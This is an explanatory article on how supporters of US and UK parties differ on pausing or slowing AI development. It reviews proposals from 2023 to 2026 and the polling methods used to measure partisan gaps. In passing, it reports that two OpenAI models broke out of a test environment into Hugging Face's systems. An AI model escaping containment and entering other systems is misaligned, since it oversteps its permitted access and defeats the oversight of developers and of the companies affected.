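# Party politics and public support for pausing AI development in the United States and the United Kingdom

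## What an AI pause means and how a partisan split is measured

An AI pause is a temporary halt to the development of more powerful artificial intelligence systems, usually until developers or governments have put stated safeguards in place. Campaigners and researchers have proposed one since spring 2023, and pollsters in the United States and the United Kingdom have asked the public about it for about as long. Most of their polls show more support than opposition, and supporters of rival parties tend to disagree less about AI than about most political issues. It is hard to tell how much less they disagree without knowing which policy the pollster described and how many people from each party answered.

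### Pause, slowdown, ban and regulation

A pause stops some development for a time. In a slowdown, companies keep training better models, but more slowly. A ban has no set end, and most bans under discussion would apply only to superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at nearly all mental tasks. Ordinary regulation puts duties on developers without setting their pace. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from the AI developer Anthropic, proposes a typical set of duties. Developers would test their models and publish a summary of the results, issue regular risk reports, and engage at least one independent evaluator.

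Regulation and a pause can overlap. A rule that no model may go on sale before it passes a safety test is regulation, but a developer whose model keeps failing is in much the same position as one under a pause. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that frontier AI companies pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should do so. Someone could reasonably agree with that and still oppose a pause that starts on a fixed date regardless of test results.

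News reports often treat these policies as one. In August 2023 Vox covered a poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, in a story about Americans wanting AI to slow down. In the poll, 72% of voters wanted slower development, 65% wanted proof of safety before release and 58% wanted thorough federal regulation. The same 1,001 people answered all three questions, so the differences between the figures come from what was asked. The 72% figure measures support for slower development, and reporting it as support for a pause would misstate the policy those voters backed.

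### The proposals since 2023

The public argument began with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key companies. If they could not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

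The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training only the very largest AI models, so the usual shorthand, "a six-month pause on AI", is wrong about both length and scope. The letter stated that it did not mean a pause on AI development in general. Nine days later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that systems already on the market could stay in use. No major lab stopped training the largest models.

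In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter and stronger appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its single sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The statement sets no fixed duration or model size, and does not specify who would enforce the prohibition or judge whether the public had bought in.

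By the definitions above this is a ban, since it has conditions for ending but no date. Its supporters disagree on the word. The Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, called it a "moratorium" in *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. His remark appears in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), where the stated aim is to keep building AI tools for health, energy and education. So a voter who wants medical AI as fast as possible can back the statement and oppose a pause.

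The release is also an example of mixed polling. Hardin reports that 73% of Americans want robust regulation, 64% think nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and 5% support the current unregulated development. In the same release, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, says that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have included everyone outside the 5%. If so, he is counting people who want ordinary rules, and perhaps people with no opinion, as opponents of a race.

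The third proposal came from employees of AI companies, more than 1,200 of whom published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the ability to pause rather than a pause itself.

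In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the letter's drafters gained signatures by avoiding the words "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown". The comments he collected from signatories support this. One OpenAI employee wrote that he was not in favour of stopping, while another, Micah Carroll, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Both could sign because the letter requested tools, not a slowdown. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), which ran the next day, lost that distinction in its headline.

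An actual call for a slowdown came in September from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the July signatories. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. His plan has three steps.

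1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

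Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and that the 2023 idea of a pause made little sense then because researchers could learn little about safety from such weak models. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". It outlines a law with five elements. Risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators are ordinary regulation. The other two, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and a general pacing of the frontier, are a slowdown. A poll question about "Amodei's plan" would therefore measure support for ordinary regulation and a slowdown together.

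### The parties and their supporters

Two parties dominate American politics, the Democrats on the left and the Republicans on the right, and almost every member of Congress belongs to one of them. Donald Trump, a Republican, won the presidency in 2024 against the Democrat Kamala Harris. For most purposes, an American poll therefore has one partisan gap, between the two parties' supporters.

Britain has more major parties than the United States, so there are more partisan gaps to measure. The centre-left Labour Party won the July 2024 general election, replacing the centre-right Conservatives, who had governed since 2010. The Liberal Democrats sit in the centre and the Greens to the left of Labour. Reform UK, a right-wing populist party led by Nigel Farage, took about 14% of the vote in 2024 and led most national polls during 2025. The Scottish National Party competes only in Scotland and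 Plaid Cymru only in Wales. Northern Ireland has its own parties, and many pollsters leave it out, so a "UK poll" often covers only Great Britain.

Five parties that stand across Britain make ten possible pairs. An analyst who compares all ten and reports the widest gap will find a gap by chance even when supporters of every party hold the same opinions. It is safer to choose the pair, for instance Labour and Reform, before looking at the results.

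Pollsters sort people by party in several ways, which produce different groups. American pollsters usually ask whether respondents think of themselves as Republicans, Democrats, independents or something else. Many then ask the large share who answer "independent" which party they lean towards, and count these leaners as supporters of that party. Leaners tend to be less attached to the party, so the gap between parties is often narrower when they are included.

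The other common method is to sort people by past vote. For a POLITICO poll of September 2026, the research firm Public First sorted 2,064 American adults by their presidential vote in 2024. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), which reports the results, calls the same groups "right" and "left" and also Republicans and Democrats, though a Trump voter need not be a Republican. Sorting by past vote leaves out everyone who didn't vote, and some people misremember or misreport how they voted. It also misses changes in party support since the last election, which matters more in Britain, where many voters have changed party since 2024. Someone who voted Conservative then and would vote Reform now is a Conservative by past vote but a Reform supporter by voting intention, the party a person would choose if an election were held tomorrow. Two British polls with identical answers on AI can therefore show different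 partisan gaps if one sorts people by past vote and the other by voting intention.

### Gap and split

A partisan gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of two parties' supporters who give the same answer. A partisan split is a gap in which most supporters of one party favour a policy and most supporters of the other oppose it.

The size of the gap in support for a pause between two parties' supporters is a poor guide to whether the parties are on opposite sides. Suppose that 80% of one party's supporters favour a pause and 20% oppose it, while in the other party 60% favour it and 40% oppose it. The gap is large, at 20 points, but there is no split, because a politician in either party who backs the pause agrees with most of their own voters. If support were instead 55% in one party and 45% in the other, with everyone else opposed, the gap would be only 10 points,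 but there would be a split, because most of one party's supporters would favour the pause and most of the other's would oppose it.

Real polls have a "don't know" option, so results can fall between partisan agreement and a partisan split. In the September poll, 58% of voters on the left wanted a pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters. Another 40% of Trump voters preferred that development continue. Because neither position had a majority among Trump voters, this is a partisan gap but not a split, though it is still some way from agreement.

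Some pollsters report net support, the percentage in favour minus the percentage against. In the first invented example, net support is plus 60 for one party and plus 20 for the other. That gap of 40 points is twice as wide as the gap in plain percentages, even though both come from the same answers, so net figures should not be compared with plain percentages.

### The margin of error of a gap

A poll of 1,000 people usually comes with a margin of error of about 3 points. That figure applies to a percentage of the whole sample. A gap compares two smaller groups, each with its own sampling error, and its margin is wider:

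margin = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two parties' supporters who give the answer, written as decimals, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. The two terms under the root are the sampling variances of the shares, which add because the groups are separate. The factor 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. If a pollster repeated the survey many times, an interval of this width around the measured gap would contain the true gap in about 95% of the repeats.

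A hypothetical poll surveys 400 supporters of each party and finds that 56% of one group and 50% of the other favour a pause. The first term is 0.56 × 0.44 / 400 = 0.000616 and the second is 0.50 × 0.50 / 400 = 0.000625. Their sum is 0.001241, its square root is about 0.0352, and 1.96 times that is 0.069, or 6.9 points. The measured gap is 6 points, so the interval runs from about −0.9 to 12.9, and the true gap might be zero or 12 points. Groups of 400 are not unusually small. In the AI Policy Institute's poll of 1,001 people, 42% sided with Trump and 47% with Joe Biden, which gives groups of roughly 420 and 470 and a margin of up to 6.6 points.

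Margins of error are often larger in British polls. With 150 supporters of one party and 100 of another, and both shares near 50%, the margin of error on the gap between the parties is about 12.7 points.

These margins of error are all too small in practice, because pollsters weight their data. They count some respondents as more than one person and others as less, so that the sample matches the population in traits such as age and education. Weighting makes the results less stable. If it raises the variance by half, a plausible amount, the margin in the worked example grows from 6.9 to about 8.5 points. The formula also assumes random samples, while many polls draw on panels of volunteers who answer online. If the Republicans who join a panel are unrepresentative of Republicans in general, a larger sample does not correct the error.

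Analysts call a gap "not significant" when it is smaller than its margin of error. This does not show that the two parties agree. If the true gap were 6 points, a poll with 400 people in each group would fail to detect it about six times in ten. Detecting a gap of that size four times in five takes nearly 1,100 people per party. Trends are even harder to detect, because the change in a gap between two polls the size of the one in the worked example has a margin of nearly 10 points.

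To show that opinion is about equal in the two parties, an analyst first chooses a gap too small to matter, say 5 points, and then checks whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and 5. Even if support were exactly 50% in both parties, this would take about 770 people from each party before weighting, so a national poll of 1,000 is too small.

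## American polls on pausing, slowing or banning advanced AI

Pollsters often ask Americans whether AI worries them or is developing too fast, but less often ask what anyone should do about its pace. Concern about AI is weak evidence of support for a pause. In a poll published in October 2026, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). People can hold that view and still oppose a pause, for example because they are concerned about China or doubt that the government could run one.

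News organisations paid for four of the polls that asked what should happen. Fox News surveyed registered voters in December 2025. Between 13 and 20 September 2026, just after Amodei published his essay, POLITICO, CBS News and Reuters all polled adults. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the CBS results, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports the Reuters results. The survey company Verasight paid for its own poll, which is reported in *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*.

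Time describes the remaining sponsor, the AI Policy Institute, as a nonprofit that advocates more caution on AI, so it is not a neutral source. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of the questions in its June 2026 poll, but its August 2023 poll, which YouGov conducted, is known mainly through Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*.

| Sponsor and pollster | Dates | Sample | Choice offered (question's own words in quotation marks) | Total | By party |
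|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, YouGov | August 2023 | 1,001 voters | Slow AI development down, or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up | Not reported |
| Verasight | 30 July–4 August 2025 | 1,509 adults | Support or oppose "a temporary pause" on AI that can "outperform humans at most tasks", to last "until stronger regulations are in place" | 67% favour, 16% oppose, 17% not sure | Not reported |
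| Fox News, Beacon Research and Shaw & Company | 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | A careful approach that manages risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid | Democrats more cautious, with majorities for care in both parties |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI "more powerful than those currently in existence", until research proves it safe, or have no regulation | 63% halt, 17% no regulation | Democrats 73% to 11%, Republicans 56% to 24% |
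| AI Policy Institute | Same poll | Same | The same temporary halt, or mandatory "guardrails" for the most advanced models | 21% halt, 66% guardrails | Democrats 26% to 64%, Republicans 18% to 69% |
| AI Policy Institute | Same poll | Same | Agree or disagree that companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans" before showing they can control them | 82% agree, 8% disagree | Democrats 84% to 8%, Republicans 83% to 8% |
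| POLITICO, Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | AI is "good enough" and development should pause to reduce risks, or it should continue for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know | Harris voters 58% to 28%, Trump voters 44% to 40% |
| CBS News, YouGov | 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | Answers included slowing AI down and stopping it completely | Slowing preferred, very few for a complete stop | Views on AI "don't closely follow" partisanship |
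| Reuters, Ipsos | 17–20 September 2026 | 1,277 adults | Slowing AI development would be a good thing, or a bad thing | 55% good, 13% bad | Not reported |

All of this fieldwork took place before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, so it does not show whether the campaign increased disagreement between the two parties' supporters.

### A pause or continued development

POLITICO's question comes closest to the actual dispute because respondents had to choose between pausing and continuing. As paraphrased in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 48% said AI is already good enough and developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% said developers should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits.

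According to The Express Tribune and to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, the poll's voters on the left were those who chose Harris in 2024. They preferred a pause by 30 points and Trump voters by 4. Both groups lean the same way, but the Trump voters' lean is too slight to rely on. The margin of error on a lead within one group needs its own formula, because the two shares come from the same people:

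margin = 1.96 × √( (p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n )

If Trump voters made up a third of the sample, or 688 people, their 44% to 40% split in favor of a pause has a margin of error of 6.8 points on the lead, before any allowance for weighting. The true figure could be a lead of almost 11 points for a pause or almost 3 for continuing. Trump voters were therefore about evenly divided, and the poll doesn't support a claim that most of them favor either side. The 14-point gap between Harris and Trump voters, though not a partisan split, is much more certain. Its margin of error would be about 5 points if both groups were that size.

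Much of the gap between Harris and Trump voters on a pause already appears in their views of the danger. In the same poll, 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Support for a pause was lower, at 58% and 44% respectively, so the gap was about 14 points on a pause, compared with 10 on the risk. These figures only partly support Landymore's conclusion that Americans largely agree about the threat and are split on how to tackle it.

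The timing may have affected both groups. Public First began interviewing the day after Amodei called for a slower pace, during a week of heavy news coverage of AI researchers' warnings. The Blaze suggests that politicians contributed to the gap, since Senator Bernie Sanders had just proposed a ban on superintelligence and Trump had rejected the idea. That is plausible, but a single poll can't show whether the gap changed after those statements.

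People who voted for neither candidate, the Americans with the weakest ties to either side, were also the least decided about a pause, but the party figures leave them out. Overall, 22% of adults didn't know, compared with 16% of Trump voters and 13% of Harris voters, so the share among everyone else must have been well above 22%. If each candidate's voters made up a third of the sample, it was about 37%.

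### How the alternative changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll is the best evidence on wording, because the same 1,007 likely voters compared three policies in pairs. The first was no regulation of AI systems, with users responsible for anything illegal. The second was guardrails, meaning compulsory safety measures and security standards for the most advanced models. The third, which the institute labelled a "ban", would have lasted only until research proved more powerful systems safe, so it was a pause by the usual definition.

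The share choosing the pause was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when it was guardrails. The description of the pause was almost identical in the two questions, so nearly all of the 42-point difference came from the alternative offered.

Voters do not necessarily dislike a pause. At least 42% of them chose it over no regulation but did not choose it over guardrails, and it was presumably a second choice for most of them. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the 63% more as a rejection of the unregulated option than as a call for prohibition, which seems right. Similarly, support for a local ban on data centres was 57% when the alternative was a centre with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when the alternative came with guardrails.

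The question's wording favored the guardrails option, though. It said guardrails would address extreme risks, including AI that helps create bioweapons or evades human control. Much of the argument over a pause is about whether anyone knows how to build such guardrails. Voters who took the description at face value had little reason to want a pause as well. The institute states that most of its questions set each option against its strongest objection, but these three contained no objections. They did not mention foreign competitors, for example, or medical advances that a pause might delay.

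In the September polls, CBS News reported that people would rather slow AI down and that very few want to stop it completely. POLITICO, which did not offer a slowdown as an option, reported 48% for a pause and 31% for continuing. The two results are consistent if some of the 48% wanted a slowdown and chose a pause as the closer option. Some of the 31% may also have wanted a slowdown but found continuing closer to their view.

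The gap between the parties also depends on the alternative. When the alternative was no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the pause, a gap of 17 points. When it was guardrails, 26% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans did, a gap of 8 points. The gap narrowed largely because far fewer people in either party chose the pause. In relative terms it widened slightly, as Republicans were 77% as likely as Democrats to choose the pause over no regulation and 69% as likely to choose it over guardrails.

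The narrower, 8-point gap may also be due to chance. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) lists 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans. The institute reports a margin of error of 4.2 points for its whole sample, compared with 3.1 for a simple random sample of that size. Widening the party margins in the same proportion gives about 9.5 points for the 17-point gap and 8.3 for the 8-point gap, so only the 17-point gap is clearly not due to chance.

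*The AI Safety Majority* nevertheless has a chapter headed "Partisan differences are negligible", in which AI Policy Institute staff give the widest partisan gap in the study as 11 points, on export controls. Their own figures show wider gaps of 17 points on a pause and 14 points on banning data centres that have no AI rules, which 63% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans supported. The chapter's chart of 15 policies includes the choice between guardrails and a pause, on which the parties are close, but omits the more divisive choice between a pause and no regulation. "Negligible" is a fair description of the gap on guardrails, which 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans preferred to no regulation, but it understates the gap on a pause.

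When the alternative was no regulation, in June, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans supported a pause. When the alternative was continued development, in September, 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters did. Support was 15 points lower on the Democratic side and 12 points lower on the Republican side, so the gap between them was similar, at 17 points in June and 14 in September. The two polls grouped people differently and drew on different populations three months apart, so the match may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that less favourable wording reduces support for a pause by about the same amount in both parties, and that Republican support falls below half first because it starts lower.

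Both of these polls ran online, and the AI Policy Institute recruited its respondents from opt-in panels, so a poll with a different kind of sample is a useful check. Fox News drew voters at random from a national voter file, and live interviewers questioned most of them by telephone. The Fox and institute polls found opposite age patterns. In the Fox poll, voters under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to support a slower pace. In the institute's poll, concern about AI rose with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those aged 65 and over. The polls asked different questions, but a complete reversal is still a reason not to trust either age pattern. Democrats were the more cautious party in both polls.

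### Conditions, definitions and endorsements

In Verasight's summer 2025 poll, 67% supported a pause, including about 36% who were strongly in favour, while 5% were strongly against. Overall support was 19 points higher than in POLITICO's poll a year later. Verasight asked about a pause that would last until regulations were stronger and cover only systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, and it credited the idea to "some experts". Any of these details could have raised support. Support could also have been higher because Verasight did not ask people to weigh the pause against the benefits of continuing development.

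The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, reported a similar level in its own survey that year, with just under two-thirds of adults in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove safety. Support was in the mid-sixties in two polls that stated a condition, and 48% in one that apparently did not. The condition may explain the difference, but the size of its effect is unknown. The AI Policy Institute varied the alternatives while keeping the rest of the question the same, but none of these polls did so with the condition.

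Attaching a condition probably affects support even more when the question is about superintelligence. In June 2026, 82% of respondents to an AI Policy Institute poll agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. That September, the communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters, defining superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% believed that humans would keep little or no control over it.

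The 82% is less impressive than it looks, because some people agree with almost any statement a pollster reads to them, and disagreeing with this one means saying that companies should be allowed to build something they can't control. Agreement was 84% among Democrats and 83% among Republicans, the smallest party difference among the policies in the table. That is weak evidence that the parties agree about anything more demanding, since there is little room for a gap when nearly everyone accepts the statement.

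The earliest polls tested another influence on support, the mention of a proposal's backers. Reason reported that almost 70% of respondents in an April 2023 YouGov poll endorsed a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The question began by saying that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter. YouGov soon tested three versions of the question in a new poll, including one that still mentioned the 1,000 signatories, and support ranged only from 58% to 61%. The fall of about 9 points from the original poll must have had some cause other than wording, perhaps a different sample or a change in the news, but differences of that size between polls do not need much explanation.

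### Competition with China

Trump's main argument against a slowdown is that China would gain from it. Several pollsters have mentioned competition in their questions, and each time only a minority favored racing ahead. In the Fox News poll, about 2 in 10 voters preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In the Reuters poll, 23% thought it more important for the United States to stay ahead of the rest of the world than to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 73% thought the opposite. In a June 2024 AI Policy Institute poll reported by Time, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI.

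These answers don't show support for a pause, because the alternative to racing was "careful" or "safely and responsibly", and someone who opposes any limit on the pace of AI development could sincerely choose either. The Reuters poll gives a rough measure of the difference. In it, 73% put safety ahead of leading the world and 55% said that slowing development would be a good thing, so at least 18% of the sample wanted safety first without calling a slowdown good.

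CBS News reports that Americans want slower AI development, but also that most of them think the United States must develop AI faster than China. Both are possible if China also slows down, or if the American lead is large enough that the United States can lose some of it and stay ahead. Otherwise Americans would have to give up one of the two, and the poll doesn't show which they would choose. The other questions in the table don't show this either, because none of them described a pause that China refuses to join.

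The closest thing to a test of the China argument is a June 2026 AI Policy Institute question about shared international safety standards for advanced AI. The question included the objection that adversaries like China would continue without restrictions. Overall, 55% supported the standards and 26% opposed them. Democrats supported them by 55% to 28% and Republicans by 49% to 33%. Overall support was far lower than the 78% who preferred guardrails to no regulation in a question that contained no objection. Some of the difference may be distaste for international agreements, but the China argument probably accounts for part of it.

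### Undecided respondents

In the Reuters poll, 32% of respondents either were not sure whether a slowdown would be good or gave no answer. When the same people had to say whether safety or staying ahead mattered more, only 4% gave no preference. The undecided evidently include people who have thought about AI. Judging a policy is harder than choosing between two values because it requires some idea of what the policy would do.

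Other pollsters record almost nobody as undecided. In the 2025 Axios Harris Poll, 77% wanted businesses to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% preferred rapid progress despite the mistakes, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). The two answers add up to 100%, as those in the Fox poll roughly do, so they include people who would have picked "not sure" if it had been offered.

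Excluding undecided respondents makes it easier to compare polls with and without a "not sure" option. Among respondents who chose a side, support was 80% in Verasight's poll, 81% in the Reuters poll and 79% in the AI Policy Institute's choice between a pause and no regulation. These figures are close to the 77% from Axios Harris and the roughly 80% from Fox, although the five questions covered quite different things. Much of the apparent disagreement among the polls comes from how many respondents each pollster recorded as undecided.

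POLITICO's poll is an exception, with 61% of people who chose a side wanting a pause. It was the only one of the six questions to combine an actual halt with a reason for continuing that did not involve rivals. On balance, that makes it the most realistic guide to how a pause would fare in a public debate, where someone would be sure to mention the benefits of continuing.

Vox reported that in the AI Policy Institute's August 2023 poll, 72% chose slowing down and 8% chose speeding up, which means 90% of those who chose a direction chose slowing down. The lower figure of 55% in the 2026 Reuters poll doesn't show that support has fallen, because the two polls asked different questions. The 2023 poll offered speeding up as the alternative, which was unusually unattractive, and people content with the current pace had no reason to choose it. Reuters asked whether a slowdown would be good or bad,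 so those people could answer "bad".

Leaving out undecided respondents barely changes the partisan gap in the POLITICO poll. Support for a pause becomes 67% among Harris voters and 52% among Trump voters, a gap of 15 points instead of 14. This does produce majority support among Trump voters, but it assumes that the undecided would divide as the other Trump voters did, which they might not. If a little over 10 points of the 16% of Trump voters who were undecided went to continued development, most Trump voters would oppose a pause that most Harris voters favour.

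## How the gap between Republicans and Democrats changed from 2021 to 2026

Pollsters have worded their questions about an AI pause too differently for the answers to be compared over time. The best record of change comes from Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan research organisation, which has asked about general concern over AI in six surveys since 2021. Respondents say whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally.

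### Concern about AI in daily life

Republicans were at first more concerned about AI than Democrats. The figures below show the share of each party, including independents who lean towards it, who felt more concerned than excited. They come from Pew Research Center (2022) and Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025).

| Survey | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
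|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% | 14 points, Republicans higher |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% | 13 points, Republicans higher |
| June 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% | 1 point, Democrats higher |

Between 2021 and 2023, concern rose by almost the same amount in both parties, so the gap hardly changed. It closed over the next two years because Republican concern fell by 9 points and Democratic concern rose by 5. The fall in Republican concern accounts for nearly two-thirds of the change in the gap since 2023. Over the whole period, concern rose by 5 points among Republicans and 20 among Democrats.

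None of this is visible in the national totals, which rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They have stayed between 50% and 52% since, and the most recent, from June 2026, is 52%. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks that figure down by age, not party, and finds the largest rise among adults under 30, from 47% to 55% in a year.

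The 2021 question was worded slightly differently. It asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and first explained that they learn tasks humans typically do. The new wording probably made little difference overall, since the total was 37% with the old wording and 38% with the new wording a year later, but it could have affected the two parties differently.

Pew's June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults was large enough to show that Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) covers a February 2026 survey of similar size and gives margins of error of 2.3 points for Republicans and 2.2 for Democrats, including the effect of weighting. The margin on the gap between them is √(2.3² + 2.2²), or 3.2 points. With a similar margin in June 2025, the true gap was probably between Republicans being 2 points more concerned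 and Democrats being 4 points more concerned, which is within 5 points either way.

The parties nearly matched on the other answers too. The local news site Mahoning Matters reports that 39% of each party felt equally concerned and excited, while 11% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats were mainly excited. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* reports that Democrats had been more likely than Republicans to choose one of those two answers in the earlier surveys.

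### Worry and regulation, April 2025 to March 2026

Pew asked people to compare their concern with their excitement, so the 9-point fall among Republicans does not necessarily mean they became less worried. Some may have moved from "more concerned" to "equally" because they became more excited while staying just as worried.

Answers to a repeated Fox News question, which covers only worry, suggest this. *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up 7 points in two years. Worry rose by 10 points among Democrats and 11 among independents, so it must have risen much less among Republicans. If each party made up about 42% of the sample in both years, the Republican rise was 2 or 3 points. A rise that small could be due to chance, but the estimate does not show a fall. Both pollsters found a clear increase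 among Democrats.

On some questions, Democrats were more worried about AI or keener to regulate it than Republicans before Pew found the parties level. In an April 2025 University of Massachusetts Amherst poll, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed that AI would threaten the future of humanity, and 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) describes the parties as "of one mind" on regulation, which somewhat overstates their agreement given the 12-point gap. It also reports that party identity had no significant effect after accounting for ideology, age, education and other traits. But most conservatives are Republicans and most liberals are Democrats, so accounting for ideology removes much of the difference between the parties. Party tells us little about someone's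 view once we know their ideology, but Democrats as a group were still more likely than Republicans to want strict regulation.

By early 2026 the size of the Democratic lead depended heavily on the question. The research company SSRS did the interviewing for two surveys that both began on 17 February. In Pew's, 43% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, a gap of 6 points. The other survey, reported in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), asked 1,330 adult citizens about regulation, and 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The gap between Democrats and Republicans on that question was 24 points, with a margin of error of about 7.

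The Annenberg question asked people both how much regulation they wanted and how they judged the record of a government that Trump was running. Besides wanting more regulation, Democrats could answer "too little" because they disapproved of Trump, while Republicans who supported him had a reason not to. Shawn Patterson Jr., an analyst at the center, said that the demand for regulation "is not a partisan issue". The parties did not take opposite sides, but the 24-point gap between them is large. The 53% of Republicans who answered "too little" is also too close to half, in a subgroup that size, to be sure of a Republican majority.

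The same survey asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. This 65-point gap was the narrowest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. In each party, 22% thought Harris would have done about the same as Trump on AI, compared with 6% or 7% on immigration. AI was therefore slightly less partisan than the other areas, but a question about two presidential candidates is bound to produce partisan answers.

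Half of employed Democrats were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 32% of employed Republicans.

### The pace of AI in July and September 2026

By January 2026, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think AI was moving too fast. Among all registered voters, 6 in 10 thought so in a poll that month, reported in Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026). In February, Pew put the overall share at 63%.

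In the Economist/YouGov poll of 25–27 July, 63% of respondents again thought AI was advancing too quickly, including 68% of Democrats, 65% of independents and 56% of Republicans. The 12-point gap between Democrats and Republicans was small compared with others in the same poll. For example, 85% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans said the United States was spending too much on the war in Iran.

Two months later, the gap was 22 points in a poll of 2,140 adults conducted by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) on 24–28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI in the United States was developing too quickly. Among all adults, 64% said this, about a quarter said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Adults under 30 were the most likely to say AI was developing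 too quickly, at 70%, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). Pointer describes the younger group as wanting AI slowed, but their answer was only that it was developing too quickly.

AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. Similar shares of the two parties rated these as extremely or very important:

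- keeping AI under human control (about 8 in 10 adults)
- protecting American workers (about 8 in 10)
- promoting technological innovation (about half)

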